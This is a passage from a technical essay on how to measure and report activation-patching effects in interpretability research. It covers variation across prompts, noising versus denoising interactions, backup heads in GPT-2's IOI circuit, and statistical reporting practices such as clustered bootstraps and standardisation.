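3. Calculate the variance of the prompt means. This estimates the variance of a plus one fifth of the variance of b.
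4. Subtract one fifth of the result of step 2 from the result of step 3.

If step 2 gives 0.60 and step 3 gives 0.52, the variance of a is 0.52 − 0.12 = 0.40. The total variance is then 1, and 60% of it comes from which corrupted prompt the researcher drew. The effect of a component like this could look very uneven across prompts in a standard experiment, but most of the unevenness would disappear after averaging over corruptions.

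Kramár and colleagues already have a data set with the right structure, with four corrupted versions of each clean prompt. They fill one IOI template with six names, using two in the clean prompt and adding a third in the corrupted one. This gives 120 pairs but only 30 different clean prompts. Pairs that share a clean prompt are not independent, so a standard error based on 120 independent observations would be too small. If the variance were 0.40 between clean prompts and 0.60 within them, the standard error would come out as 0.09 instead of 0.14.

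The repeated corruptions should all follow one rule, such as replacing a name with another random name, because changing the rule changes the effect being measured. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts with random noise, the method selected different edges at different noise strengths.

A researcher can measure the approximation error by running exact patching on some of the same pairs and subtracting one score from the other. Syed and colleagues compared approximate and exact scores on a small model that completes documentation in computer code and found a weak correlation (R² = 0.27).

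Subtracting the variance of the exact effects from the variance of the approximate effects would not give the variance of the error. In Méloux and colleagues' data, the approximate effects varied more relative to their mean than the exact effects did, but generally had a lower standard deviation. Their standard deviation can only be lower if the errors partly offset the exact effects, for example because the approximation underestimates large effects.

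### A depth effect that came from spaces

In *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization* (October 2026), Li, Li and colleagues show that pooling can produce a finding that replicates across models but provides little information about the task. Researchers often perturb a model's early or late layers, measure how much its predictions worsen on two collections of text, and conclude that some layers specialise in one kind of text. Li, Li and colleagues examined one such contrast between GSM8K (school maths problems with solutions) and Wikitext (Wikipedia articles). They perturbed whole bands of layers instead of patching single components, but averaged over predicted tokens just as patching studies average over prompts.

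They moved the output of every layer in the first or last third of the model 20% of the way towards its average at the same position. They defined damage as the resulting drop in accuracy when the model predicts the token three positions ahead, and calculated

(early damage on maths − early damage on Wikipedia) − (late damage on maths − late damage on Wikipedia)

A positive result suggests that the early layers are especially important for maths. The result was positive in all five models tested. In three of these models, the predicted tokens were then separated into whitespace, numbers, punctuation, function words such as "the", and content words.

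| Tokens included | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Whitespace only | +0.52 | +0.82 | +0.72 |
| All except whitespace | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |
| All, with Wikitext's mix of types in both sets | −0.012 | −0.012 | +0.007 |

The finding disappears when token types are analyzed separately. None of the four types other than whitespace has a positive estimate in any of the three models, and leaving out whitespace reverses the sign of the overall estimate in all three. Giving both collections Wikitext's mix of token types reverses the sign in two models, but not in Gemma, where the whitespace effect outweighs the other types even though whitespace makes up only 2.7% of the tokens.

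The effect has little to do with mathematical reasoning. Perturbing the late layers made a single space the model's top prediction at 70–91% of the positions in the maths solutions, whatever the right answer was. Since a space is often the right answer there, accuracy on whitespace rose from about 2% to 79–95%. Perturbing the late layers therefore raised the maths score, which made the early layers look more important by comparison.

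The difference in mix explains only about a fifth of the contrast in Qwen. Whitespace makes up 8.1% of the predicted tokens in the maths solutions and 2.5% in Wikitext. With the maths mix in both collections, the contrast would still be +0.021, compared with +0.025 in the original data. Most of the contrast therefore comes from a very large effect on a small share of tokens, as with component 2. Based on the Qwen figures in the table, the contrast changes sign when whitespace makes up about 4.5% of the tokens in both collections.

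Some pooled contrasts don't collapse like this. Li and colleagues also rated pairs of text collections for risk, based on statistics such as how often each collection contains whitespace tokens. Leaving out whitespace reversed all 14 positive results on pairs with high or medium risk, and 2 of 10 on the other pairs.

Separating token types is not always enough either. In a variant that predicts the next token and uses a different perturbation, content words alone gave a positive contrast in five models, from +0.009 to +0.015. The unperturbed models predicted more of the content words correctly in the maths text, so the perturbation could undo more correct predictions there. The researchers then split the words by whether the unperturbed model predicted them correctly, and weighted the two groups by their Wikitext shares in both collections. With this weighting, the contrast was between −0.003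 and +0.003, and every interval included zero.

The pooled number in this study is a correct average of real predictions, but some of those are predictions of spaces, so it would be a mistake to interpret the average as a fact about maths.

### When the question concerns the average

The average effect is the right number for someone who wants to know how much corrupting a component would change the mean logit difference on prompts with the 600/300/100 mix. For that question, components 1 and 2 are equally important, component 3 does not matter, and a narrow interval around the average is what they need. But the prompts must have the mix they care about, and the mean of the metric must be the quantity they care about.

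*MIB* distinguishes two goals that researchers often confuse: finding the components that improve performance, and finding every component with a strong effect, including harmful ones. It considers both goals valid but notes that studies sometimes select components for one and evaluate the circuit for the other. A signed average can serve the first goal, but it is unsuitable for the second if a component helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

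Most circuit research is about how a model performs a task, and the claim that a head copies the correct name to the output describes what happens on individual prompts. An average effect of 0.5 supports that claim much better if the head contributes 0.5 on every prompt than if it contributes 5 on a tenth of them and nothing on the rest.

The average may not be enough even for a purely practical question. Suppose the model's logit difference is 0.5 on every prompt, and an engineer disables component 3 because its average effect is zero. The logit difference falls to −0.5 on the first group, rises to 2.5 on the second and stays at 0.5 on the third. The mean is still 0.5, but accuracy drops from 100% to 40%.

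## Why one component has different effects on different prompts

The effect of patching a head depends on what the rest of the model is doing. A head that copies "Mary" to the output has a large effect if no other component has done so, and a small one if several already have. The rest of the model is in a different state on every prompt, so the same head can have a different effect on each. Interaction effects capture this dependence, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues show how to isolate them by patching in both directions, noising and denoising.

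### Two indirect effects from four runs

Let Y(x, m) again be the metric when the model reads prompt x with the component's activation set to m, and let M(x) be the component's natural activation on x. A pair of prompts gives four possible runs. The values below are invented, and each is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

| | Component has its clean activation | Component has its corrupted activation |
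|---|---|---|
| Model reads the clean prompt | Y(x, M(x)) = 4.0 | Y(x, M(x_corr)) = 3.7 |
| Model reads the corrupted prompt | Y(x_corr, M(x)) = 2.5 | Y(x_corr, M(x_corr)) = 0 |

Noising compares the two runs in the first row, and denoising compares the two in the second:

noising effect = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x_corr)) = 0.3

denoising effect = Y(x_corr, M(x)) − Y(x_corr, M(x_corr)) = 2.5

Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the first the natural indirect effect and the second the pure indirect effect. Both are "indirect" because they concern the part of the prompt's influence that passes through the component. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls them the total natural indirect effect and the pure natural indirect effect. Because the names vary, it is safer to say which prompt the model was reading.

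The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

interaction = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x_corr)) − Y(x_corr, M(x)) + Y(x_corr, M(x_corr))

The first two terms are the noising effect, and the last two are the denoising effect with its sign reversed. Therefore

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

In the example, this is 2.5 − 2.2 = 0.3. The identity holds on every pair and needs no assumptions about the model. Epidemiologists use the same expression. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives it as the mediated interaction in Tyler VanderWeele's four-way decomposition.

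If the interaction is negative, the component contributes less when the rest of the model has clean input, often because other components supply the same information. If it is positive, the component contributes more, because other components use its output. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an extreme example of a positive interaction from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease jointly with them. Activating the proteins without the drug does nothing, so the denoising effect through the proteins is zero. Giving the drug without activating the proteins also does nothing, so the noising effect equals the drug's total effect.

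### Interaction as curvature

Let δ_M be the change in the vector that a head adds to the model's running sum when the prompt goes from corrupted to clean, and let δ_B be the change in everything else that reaches the sum at the same layer. Let Ψ be the function by which the later layers map the running sum to the metric. If the sum on the corrupted prompt is z, the four runs evaluate Ψ at z, z + δ_M, z + δ_B and z + δ_M + δ_B, which are the corners of a parallelogram.

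Denoising measures how much Ψ changes along the edge from z to z + δ_M. Noising measures the change along the opposite edge, after everything else has moved by δ_B. If Ψ is flat, like a tilted plane, the two changes are equal. If it is curved, they can differ, and Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the difference is

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

H is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. It measures how much the slope of Ψ in one direction changes as the running sum moves in another.

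The interaction is zero if δ_M or δ_B is zero, meaning that changing the prompt leaves either the head or everything else unchanged. It is also zero if Ψ has no curvature, or if the curvature linking the two directions averages to zero. Real models have several sources of curvature, including attention, the activation functions in MLP layers and the rescaling of the running sum. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues gradually moved the activations of six IOI heads towards their corrupted values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

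All three factors in the formula can change from one prompt pair to the next. Different names change δ_M, a different template changes δ_B, and H depends on where the parallelogram lies in the curved function. A head can therefore have different effects even if it adds one fixed vector on every clean prompt and another on every corrupted prompt. Suppose a second pair has the same denoising effect as the pair above, 2.5, but the other name-copying heads are weaker there and the interaction is only −0.5. The noising effect is then 2.0 instead of 0.3.

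### Single heads in GPT-2 small

Vaidvanathan and colleagues computed both effects for all 144 heads on 1,000 IOI pairs, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. These are the means for seven heads in the circuit, in logits:

| Head | Role in the IOI circuit | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
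| Layer 10, head 10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| Layer 3, head 0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

Name movers copy the correct name to the output. Head 9 in layer 9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, but the interaction removes 89% of that effect, and the head ranks only twelfth by noising. Head 6 in the same layer ranks second by denoising and 142nd by noising. Corrupting head 6 in a clean run raises the logit difference, so a researcher who used only noising would mistake one of the three main name movers for a harmful head.

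For the induction and duplicate token heads, by contrast, nearly all of the noising effect is interaction. These heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and the S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this signal to steer the name movers away from the repeated name. In a corrupted run, the prompt contains neither "John" nor "Mary", so restoring the signal cannot help the name movers choose between them. A ranking by denoising would leave out most of these heads, even though several are among the ten most important by noising.

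Neither estimate is uniquely correct. Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend treating the interaction as information about a component's role rather than an error to remove. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who argue the same for medicine in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*.

### How much the interaction varies between prompts

Most of the paper's results, including the table above, are averages over prompts, so they help explain why effects depend on the prompt more than they measure how much. In the appendix, the standard deviation of the denoising effect exceeds the size of its mean for 22 of the 26 circuit heads. This is partly because nine of those heads have mean denoising effects no larger than 0.021, which almost any variation would exceed.

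The paper's confidence intervals are more informative because they let us estimate how much each effect varies across prompts. With 1,000 pairs, the standard deviation is about 16 times the half-width of a 95% interval. For head 9 in layer 9, the estimated standard deviations are 1.18 for the denoising effect, 1.06 for the interaction and 0.60 for the noising effect. The noising effect is the sum of the other two, so it can vary less than either only if they tend to offset each other. The figures imply a correlation of about −0.86 between the denoising effect and the interaction, so the head tends to be more redundant with the rest of the model on prompts where it could do more by itself.

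A standard deviation of 0.60 is still twice the mean noising effect of 0.294. If the effects were normally distributed, corrupting this head would raise the logit difference on about 31% of prompts. By the same calculation, the standard deviation of the noising effect exceeds the size of its mean for about 15 of the 26 heads.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, directly measured variation across prompts in self-repair, in which later components compensate for the loss of an earlier one. They compared a head's direct effect with how much the logit of the correct next token falls when the head's output is replaced. The direct effect is the amount the head's output adds to that logit without passing through later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

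Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of individual heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for several of their models. For many heads in later layers, the model partly compensated on average, but the amount of this self-repair differed greatly between tokens. For some heads in Pythia-410M, it ranged from almost none to more than the head's whole direct effect, in which case the model did better without the head's contribution. They warn that averaging over all tokens hides much of this variation.

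One cause is layer normalisation, which divides the running sum by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head whose output points in a similar direction to the rest of the sum shortens the sum, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, although they consider the figure only a rough guide. Individual neurons also contribute, but which ones do varies from token to token. On the tokens where self-repair was strongest for one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors more than 16% of the time.

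### Close and distant corruptions

If interactions were small, noising and denoising would rank heads in nearly the same order. The first version of Vaidvanathan and colleagues' paper reports Spearman rank correlations between the mean effects, where 1 means identical rankings.

| Task and corruption | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, singular and plural exchanged | 0.989 |
| IOI, names swapped | 0.919 |
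| Gender bias, profession exchanged | 0.826 |
| Greater-than, start year changed to end in 01 | 0.517 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | 0.509 |

They conclude that the rankings agree when the clean and corrupted prompts are similar, since δ_M and δ_B are then small. This fits the formula, but similarity probably isn't the whole explanation. The greater-than corruption changes only the last two digits of one year, yet its correlation is almost as low as that of IOI with three new names.

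The symmetry of the data set may matter as much. If it also contains each pair with the clean and corrupted prompts swapped, noising a head on one version is the same experiment as denoising it on the other, so the interactions on the two versions have opposite signs and average to zero, however large they are.

The mean interaction is therefore close to zero in a data set where both directions are equally common. This could hold for swapped names and for singular and plural subjects, but not for greater-than, where the corrupted year always ends in 01. Vaidvanathan and colleagues' results for IOI with swapped names support this reading. When they patched many heads at once, the interaction terms averaged near zero but varied more between pairs than the summed denoising effects did. Agreement between two average rankings is thus weak evidence that the effects agree on individual prompts.

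### Backup heads and joint knockouts

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by corrupting the three name movers together and looking for heads that then had a large effect on the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows how much such backups can mask the effect of an ablation. In its IOI experiments, the intact model had a mean logit difference of 2.57, and ablating the three name movers together reduced it by only 0.28. Ablating them together with the eight backups reduced it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the eleven single-head effects, 0.67. The effects of a random set of eleven heads were approximately additive.

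Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured how much the noising effect of each of the eight backup heads changes once the three name movers are corrupted, and the heads differ. For head 2 in layer 10, the effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a backup. For head 10 in the same layer, it stays at about 0.1, even though this head has the most negative interaction of the eight. Its contribution must overlap with something other than the three name movers. A negative interaction therefore shows that a head matters less in a clean run, but not what makes it redundant.

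A later component can compensate for an ablated one by ceasing to oppose it, without a backup head switching on. Rushing and Nanda describe a component that adds x to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. *Copy Suppression* (2023) finds that the two negative name movers account for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are ablated, and that backup heads use a different mechanism. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that heads already oppose each other in the clean model, and that the apparent repair is the loss of this opposition.

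Interactions between components can also make their joint effect smaller than the sum of their separate effects. S-inhibition heads depend on the output of induction heads, so corrupting either disrupts much of the same computation. Head 6 in layer 8 and head 5 in layer 5 have noising effects of 1.21 and 1.08, but corrupting both has an effect of 1.79 rather than the sum of 2.30.

### Low averages that a per-prompt plot cannot explain

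A component's average noising effect can be low because the effect varies in sign or size between prompts, or because other components mask it on nearly every prompt. A histogram of per-prompt effects shows variation but not masking. If a backup replaces a head perfectly on every prompt, the head's histogram looks the same as one for a head that does nothing.

Masking explains most of why head 9 in layer 9 has a low average effect. If the head's interaction were normally distributed across pairs, it would be negative on about 98% of them. Per-prompt noising effects would show that the head's measured effect varies, but not that the head can contribute 2.6 logits when the rest of the model has corrupted input.

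*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects this problem to a puzzle in philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same time. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw and also without Billy's, so removing one throw at a time would identify neither as a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the related case of preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first, and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. Mueller classifies backup heads as a case of preemption.

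He expects single ablations to find the primary cause in such cases and miss only the backup. Heimersheim and Nanda are similarly optimistic, because backups usually make up only part of a loss. They cite an estimate of 70%, which would leave the primary component's effect smaller but still visible. The name movers are less encouraging, because one keeps only 11% of its denoising effect under noising and another's effect changes sign.

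True overdetermination may be rarer. Mueller notes that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that when several components cause the same effect, each usually adds a measurable amount. The greater-than results of Vaidvanathan and colleagues are consistent with this. Ablating one early MLP layer of GPT-2 small causes a loss of 0.37 logits and ablating the next causes a loss of 0.52, but ablating both causes a loss of 1.11. The two layers are partly redundant, so single ablations show an effect for each layer but understate their joint importance.

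Mueller argues against accepting a few missed components in exchange for a faster search, because the omissions may not be random. If models encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single ablations will systematically miss the more redundant kinds. He recommends counting a component as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or if inserting its activation produces the behaviour, which means using both noising and denoising. In GPT-2 small, this would identify the name movers through denoising and the induction heads through noising.

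Measuring both the denoising and noising effects can still miss a backup head. Head 2 in layer 11 has a denoising effect of −0.361 and a noising effect of −0.359, so it looks harmful in both directions, with almost no interaction. But when all three name movers are corrupted, its noising effect becomes +0.24. Corrupting only head 9 in layer 9 changes that noising effect by less than 0.01, so testing the head jointly with that name mover would not have revealed the change of sign. Testing every combination is impractical, because 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. Wang and colleagues found this head because they already suspected that the three name movers shared a function and removed them as a group.

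## Reporting effects by prompt and by group

The researcher has an effect for every component on every prompt, and can also sort the prompts into strata, which are groups whose effects are reported separately, such as one group for each template. Publishing all of this takes little extra work, since computing the average already required every per-prompt effect. Readers need this data to check whether the average describes most prompts and to calculate the average for their own mix of prompts.

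### State what the number estimates

An estimand is the quantity that a study sets out to estimate. Remiro-Azócar argues that research questions in medicine are incomplete without the summary measure, such as a risk difference or an odds ratio. He notes that a common checklist (population, intervention, comparator, outcome) leaves it out. "The effect of head 9 in layer 9" is incomplete in the same way. A fuller version would be:

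*The mean fall in the logit difference between the two names when head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small takes its activation from a prompt with three unrelated names, over IOI prompts drawn equally from 15 templates.*

This gives the metric, the corruption, the prompt distribution and the direction of patching. For this head, switching from noising to denoising raises the average from 0.29 to 2.58 logits. The two directions can disagree even more in larger models. In GPT-2 medium, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.15 between them on IOI, so a reader who guessed the wrong direction would get an almost unrelated ranking of heads.

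Some studies need to state more than this. *Causality ≠ Invariance*, for example, inserts a head's mean activation over many clean runs instead of its activation on one prompt. The sign convention and the patched token positions also belong in the description.

### One row per prompt and component

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend keeping patching results in one large table, with a row for each experiment and a column for each metric. For analysis by group, each row also needs labels for the clean prompt, the corrupted prompt, the template and the component.

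Storing the logits of both answers, before and after patching, is better than storing only their difference. Readers can then compute the logit difference, the two-name probability and which name ranks higher. With one more number per run, the log-sum-exp of the logits over the whole vocabulary, they can also compute the probability of either name among all tokens. KL divergence needs its own column because two logits are not enough to reconstruct it.

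Researchers who evaluate language models have a similar problem. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, takes a table of items instead of two overall scores. According to its documentation, general statistics packages offer intervals and bootstraps but aren't designed for data in which many rows share a question. The same problem applies to patching.

### Show the distribution beside the mean

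A table of many components can summarize each component's effects with the mean, the standard deviation, a few quantiles and the share of prompts with each sign, since histograms would take up too much space. Exact zeros are rare in real data, so it helps to count effects below some small magnitude, such as 0.05 logits, as close to zero.

In the earlier example with groups of 600, 300 and 100 prompts, the row for component 3 would show that it has an average effect of zero but helps on 60% of prompts and hurts on 30%. For component 2, a median of 0 and a 95th percentile of 5 would strongly suggest that its average effect of 0.5 comes from a small group of prompts.

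Counts are also useful for comparing interventions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues report that on 860 of their 1,000 prompt pairs, ablating every head in GPT-2 small hurts IOI less than ablating the circuit alone. This rules out the possibility that a few odd prompts explain the overall difference.

### Group means and the mix behind the average

An overall average should come with the mean, the number of prompts and an interval for each group, and with the share of each group in the average. Anyone can then calculate the average for another mix. Statisticians call this standardisation:

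standardised effect = Σ (share of group g in the chosen mix) × (mean effect in group g)

Component 3 has group means of 1, −2 and 0. If each group made up a third of the prompts, Component 3 would average (1 − 2 + 0) / 3 = −0.33. Component 2, with group means of 0, 0 and 5, would average 1.67.

| | Average with shares of 60%, 30% and 10% | Average with equal thirds |
|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
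| Component 2 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| Component 3 | 0 | −0.33 |

Neither mix is more correct. Equal shares are a reasonable convention if nobody knows how common each kind of prompt is. *Causality ≠ Invariance* gives data sets equal shares by averaging the effects within each one and then averaging those means, so a data set with 50 prompts counts as much as one with 500.

Standardisation can make the estimate less precise. If effects had a standard deviation of 1 within each group, the standard error of the average would rise from 0.032 with the original mix to 0.041 with equal thirds, because the smallest group's 100 prompts would receive a third of the weight.

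The formula works for mean logit differences, mean probabilities and accuracy, but not for a pooled log-odds effect. For a pooled log-odds effect, the researcher must average the probabilities first and then convert the averages to log-odds. In the 4-and-0 example, where patching lowers every logit difference by 2, suppose the target mix has 20% confident prompts and 80% undecided ones.

1. The mean clean probability is 0.2 × 0.982 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.596.
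2. The mean patched probability is 0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.119 = 0.272.
3. In log-odds, these are 0.39 and −0.99, so the pooled effect is −1.38, not −2.

Jansen and colleagues likewise recommend predicting the value of medical treatments in a population by calculating at the individual level for as long as possible and averaging at the end.

### Predicting effects on new prompts

A standardised average correctly describes the sampled prompts after reweighting. Using it to predict the average on new prompts requires further assumptions. The model, metric, corruption and direction of patching must stay the same. Every group in the new mix must also occur in the old data, because reweighting can't estimate the effect on a kind of sentence that nobody tested.

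The hardest condition to check is that each group has the same mean effect in the new prompts as in the old ones. Suppose component 2's effect of 5 in the smallest group is an average of 10 on sentences that mention a place and 0 on sentences that don't. If none of the new prompts mention a place, the right prediction for that group is 0. For patients, the equivalent condition from Jansen and colleagues is that anything that changes the treatment's effect must either define the subgroups or be distributed similarly within them in both populations.

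Predicting a pooled log-odds effect also requires the clean logit differences within each group to have a similar distribution in the new prompts and the original ones. Predicting the mean effect in logits doesn't require this if a component's effect is unrelated to the clean logit difference. In a real model the two will often be related, so it's worth patching about a hundred of the new prompts and comparing the result with the prediction.

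### Small groups

With 15 templates and 60 prompts, each template has only four prompts, and its mean may be mostly noise. Using the overall mean for every template would remove the noise but also any real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise, which a multilevel model provides by treating the template effects as draws from a common distribution. (It has nothing to do with the pooled log-odds effect.) In the simplest case, the estimate for a template is

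λ × (template mean) + (1 − λ) × (overall mean), with λ = B² / (B² + W² / n)

Here B is the standard deviation of the true effects between templates, W is the standard deviation of effects within a template, and n is the template's number of prompts. Suppose B is 0.5, W is 1.5 and the overall mean is 0.5. A template with a mean of 2 over four prompts has a λ of 0.31, so its estimate is 0.96, which is most of the way to the overall mean. With 100 prompts, λ would be 0.92 and the estimate 1.88.

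Partial pooling helps most when there are many small groups. With only three groups, the data contain little information about B. Partial pooling can also hide the effect a researcher is looking for. If a component has an effect on one template and none on the other 14, a model that assumes normally distributed template effects will pull the estimate for that one template towards zero. Publishing the raw means beside the adjusted ones lets readers spot this.

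Méloux and colleagues suggest trying estimators that shrink noisy scores in this way when selecting circuits, but have not tested them. Some related evidence comes from model evaluation, where *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulates tests whose questions fall into related groups and finds that standard confidence intervals can fail. The paper singles out a Bayesian model that applies partial pooling to accuracy by giving each group its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around a common rate.

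### Resample templates, not just prompts

Prompts from one template are more alike than prompts from different templates, so 1,000 templated prompts can contain much less information than 1,000 independent ones. Suppose component 2's 1,000 prompts come from 20 templates with 50 prompts each, and the 100 prompts with an effect of 5 all come from two of these templates. The usual interval around the mean of 0.5, which runs from 0.41 to 0.59, assumes that the 100 large effects are independent observations, although only two sentence structures produced them.

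A clustered bootstrap draws 20 templates with replacement, takes all the prompts of each drawn template, computes the average, and repeats this many times. In about 12% of the draws, neither of the two special templates appears, so the average is zero. The resulting 95% interval, from 0 to 1.25, is a much more realistic range for what another researcher would find with 20 new templates.

If the researcher cares only about these 20 templates, it is better to keep every template and resample the prompts within each one. In this example the interval would then have no width, since all prompts from one template have the same effect. The report should therefore specify which population the interval refers to. If prompts also share names or other words, resampling templates alone may still give intervals that are too narrow.

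The size of this problem varies across real evaluations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024; not the Miller who tested the IOI circuit) compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for related questions. The adjusted errors were 1.10 times as large on RACE-H and 3.05 times as large on DROP, which both have several questions about each passage. They were 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in several languages. Translations of one problem are perhaps the closest equivalent to one template filled with different names. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters alongside the number of questions, and patching studies could likewise report the number of templates alongside the number of prompts.

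He also recommends computing differences question by question when comparing two models on the same test. The same method works for comparing two components on the same prompts. Suppose two heads have average effects of 0.5 and 0.4 on 1,000 independent prompts. Each head's effects have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the two heads' effects have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts. If we treat the two averages as independent, their difference of 0.1 has a standard error of 0.067, so it looks like noise. If we instead subtract the effects on each prompt and average the results, the standard error is 0.030, and the difference is more than three standard errors from zero.

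### Is the circuit stable?

Researchers who select a circuit from average effects also need to know whether another sample would have given the same circuit. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the selection on at least 100 bootstrap resamples and reporting the mean overlap between pairs of the resulting circuits. They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard index is at least 0.8. At 0.8, two circuits of equal size share about 89% of their edges. They also recommend reporting the variation in how often the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

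They stress that the threshold of 0.8 is preliminary and needs wider discussion, and that a circuit below it may still be worth reporting with a warning. Their results come from three simple tasks and mostly from one family of gradient-based methods. The index counts all edges equally, so a circuit with a stable core can fall below the threshold if its minor edges change.

Their own results suggest using the threshold as a signal for closer inspection rather than as a pass mark. Only one of their eight model-task combinations exceeded 0.8, and its circuit had a single edge. A method that always picks the same edge is perfectly stable, even if that edge explains little of the behaviour.

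Reporting how often each edge appears across circuits is more informative than reporting a single overlap score. Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits from GPT-2 small on the greater-than task, varying both the data and the method's settings. Of the model's 32,491 edges, 464 appeared in at least one circuit, 94 in at least 30% of circuits, and seven in more than 80%. A researcher could reasonably make stronger claims about those seven than about the rest.

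### Selecting edges by bootstrapped scores

Bootstrapping can also help select edges. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that some edges' average scores were positive in one sample of prompts and negative in another. Over ten samples, the sign changed for 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small on IOI and 6.5% of those in Qwen-2.5 on a multiple-choice task. They drew ten bootstrap samples, computed an interval for each edge's score and discarded edges whose interval was not clearly on one side of a threshold.

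On the validation data, bootstrapping alone raised CPR, which is higher for circuits that perform the task well, in all six combinations of model and task. But CMD, which measures any departure from the full model's behaviour, got worse in four of the six. For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, CMD rose from 0.025 to 0.285. One possible reason is that edges with inconsistent signs contribute to the model's behaviour, so removing them can improve performance while making the circuit less like the model.

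For the test data, they combined bootstrapping with an optimiser that chooses all edges jointly instead of one at a time. CPR improved in four of six cases, by about 1% to 11%, and fell by up to 3% in the other two. They give no intervals for these changes, and the multiple-choice test set has only 50 prompts, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports results for the team's methods on a separate, private test set. Compared with a standard version of attribution patching, CPR was better in seven of nine cases. CMD was better in three, equal to two decimal places in three and worse in three, including a rise from 0.14 to 0.45 for Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions. The entry's label lists bootstrapping alongside the optimiser and a rule that reserves part of the circuit for positive edges, so these results don't show what bootstrapping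 alone contributed.

Nikankin and colleagues also used an interval that is narrower than a normal 95% interval. The standard deviation of a score across bootstrap samples already estimates the standard error of that score. They divide it by the square root of the number of bootstrap samples, which makes the interval about three times too narrow with ten samples. With a threshold of zero, more than half of the edges with no true average effect would pass, instead of about 5%. Drawing more bootstrap samples would make the filter even more lenient. The experiments therefore test a fairly weak filter, and a stricter one could do better or worse.

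### What better reporting can fix

| Problem | What to report | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of opposite sign cancel | Share of prompts with each sign, histogram | Why the sign changes |
| A large effect on a few prompts gives a small average | Quantiles, group means | Effects on kinds of prompts outside the sample |
| A few prompts make a component look important everywhere | Median, share of effects close to zero | What those prompts have in common, unless a group matches them |
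| The average depends on the mix | Group means and counts, standardised average | Differences within groups |
| Many prompts share a template | Number of templates, clustered interval | How far a handful of templates represents others |
| Metrics rank components differently | Each metric on the same rows | Which metric fits the question |
| Backup components mask an effect on every prompt | Denoising effects, joint ablations | Combinations that nobody tested |
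| The effect differs between groups | Interval for the difference | Whether the groups use different mechanisms |

Per-prompt and group results are enough to reveal cancellation, dilution and dependence on the mix of prompts. They do not determine which metric to use, and noising effects alone cannot reveal a component if backup components take over its role on every prompt.

Patching a head can have different effects in two groups of prompts even if the head does the same thing in both, because the rest of the model may behave differently. To test whether the head's mechanism differs, a researcher would need to compare what the head reads and writes in each group, or patch its connections to particular later components.

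### Costs

Storage is rarely a problem for attention heads. In GPT-2 small, patching the heads on 1,000 prompts produces 144,000 rows. Patching all 32,491 edges on the same prompts produces 32 million rows, or about 130 megabytes for each column of four-byte numbers. Larger models have many more edges, so it may be sensible to keep full results only for edges that pass a low threshold and for a random sample of the rest.

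Computing exact effects takes more compute. Méloux and colleagues estimate two model runs per edge and prompt, which is 65 million runs in this example. Saving the clean results would roughly halve that number. Reporting the individual effects requires no extra runs, but patching in both directions doubles the number, and using five corrupted prompts for each clean prompt multiplies it by five. Bootstrapping takes little compute if the method scores every edge on the intact model, because the researcher can resample the saved scores. A method that removes edges one by one and rescores the rest must run again for every resample.

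Splitting the results also increases the risk of false discoveries. With 144 heads and 15 templates, there are 2,160 group means. If all the true effects were zero, about 108 of the 95% intervals would still exclude zero. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of tests, which here means requiring an effect of about 4.2 standard errors instead of 2. That threshold is hard to reach for templates with few prompts. It is often better to explore all the group means, choose a few comparisons, and test only those on new prompts.

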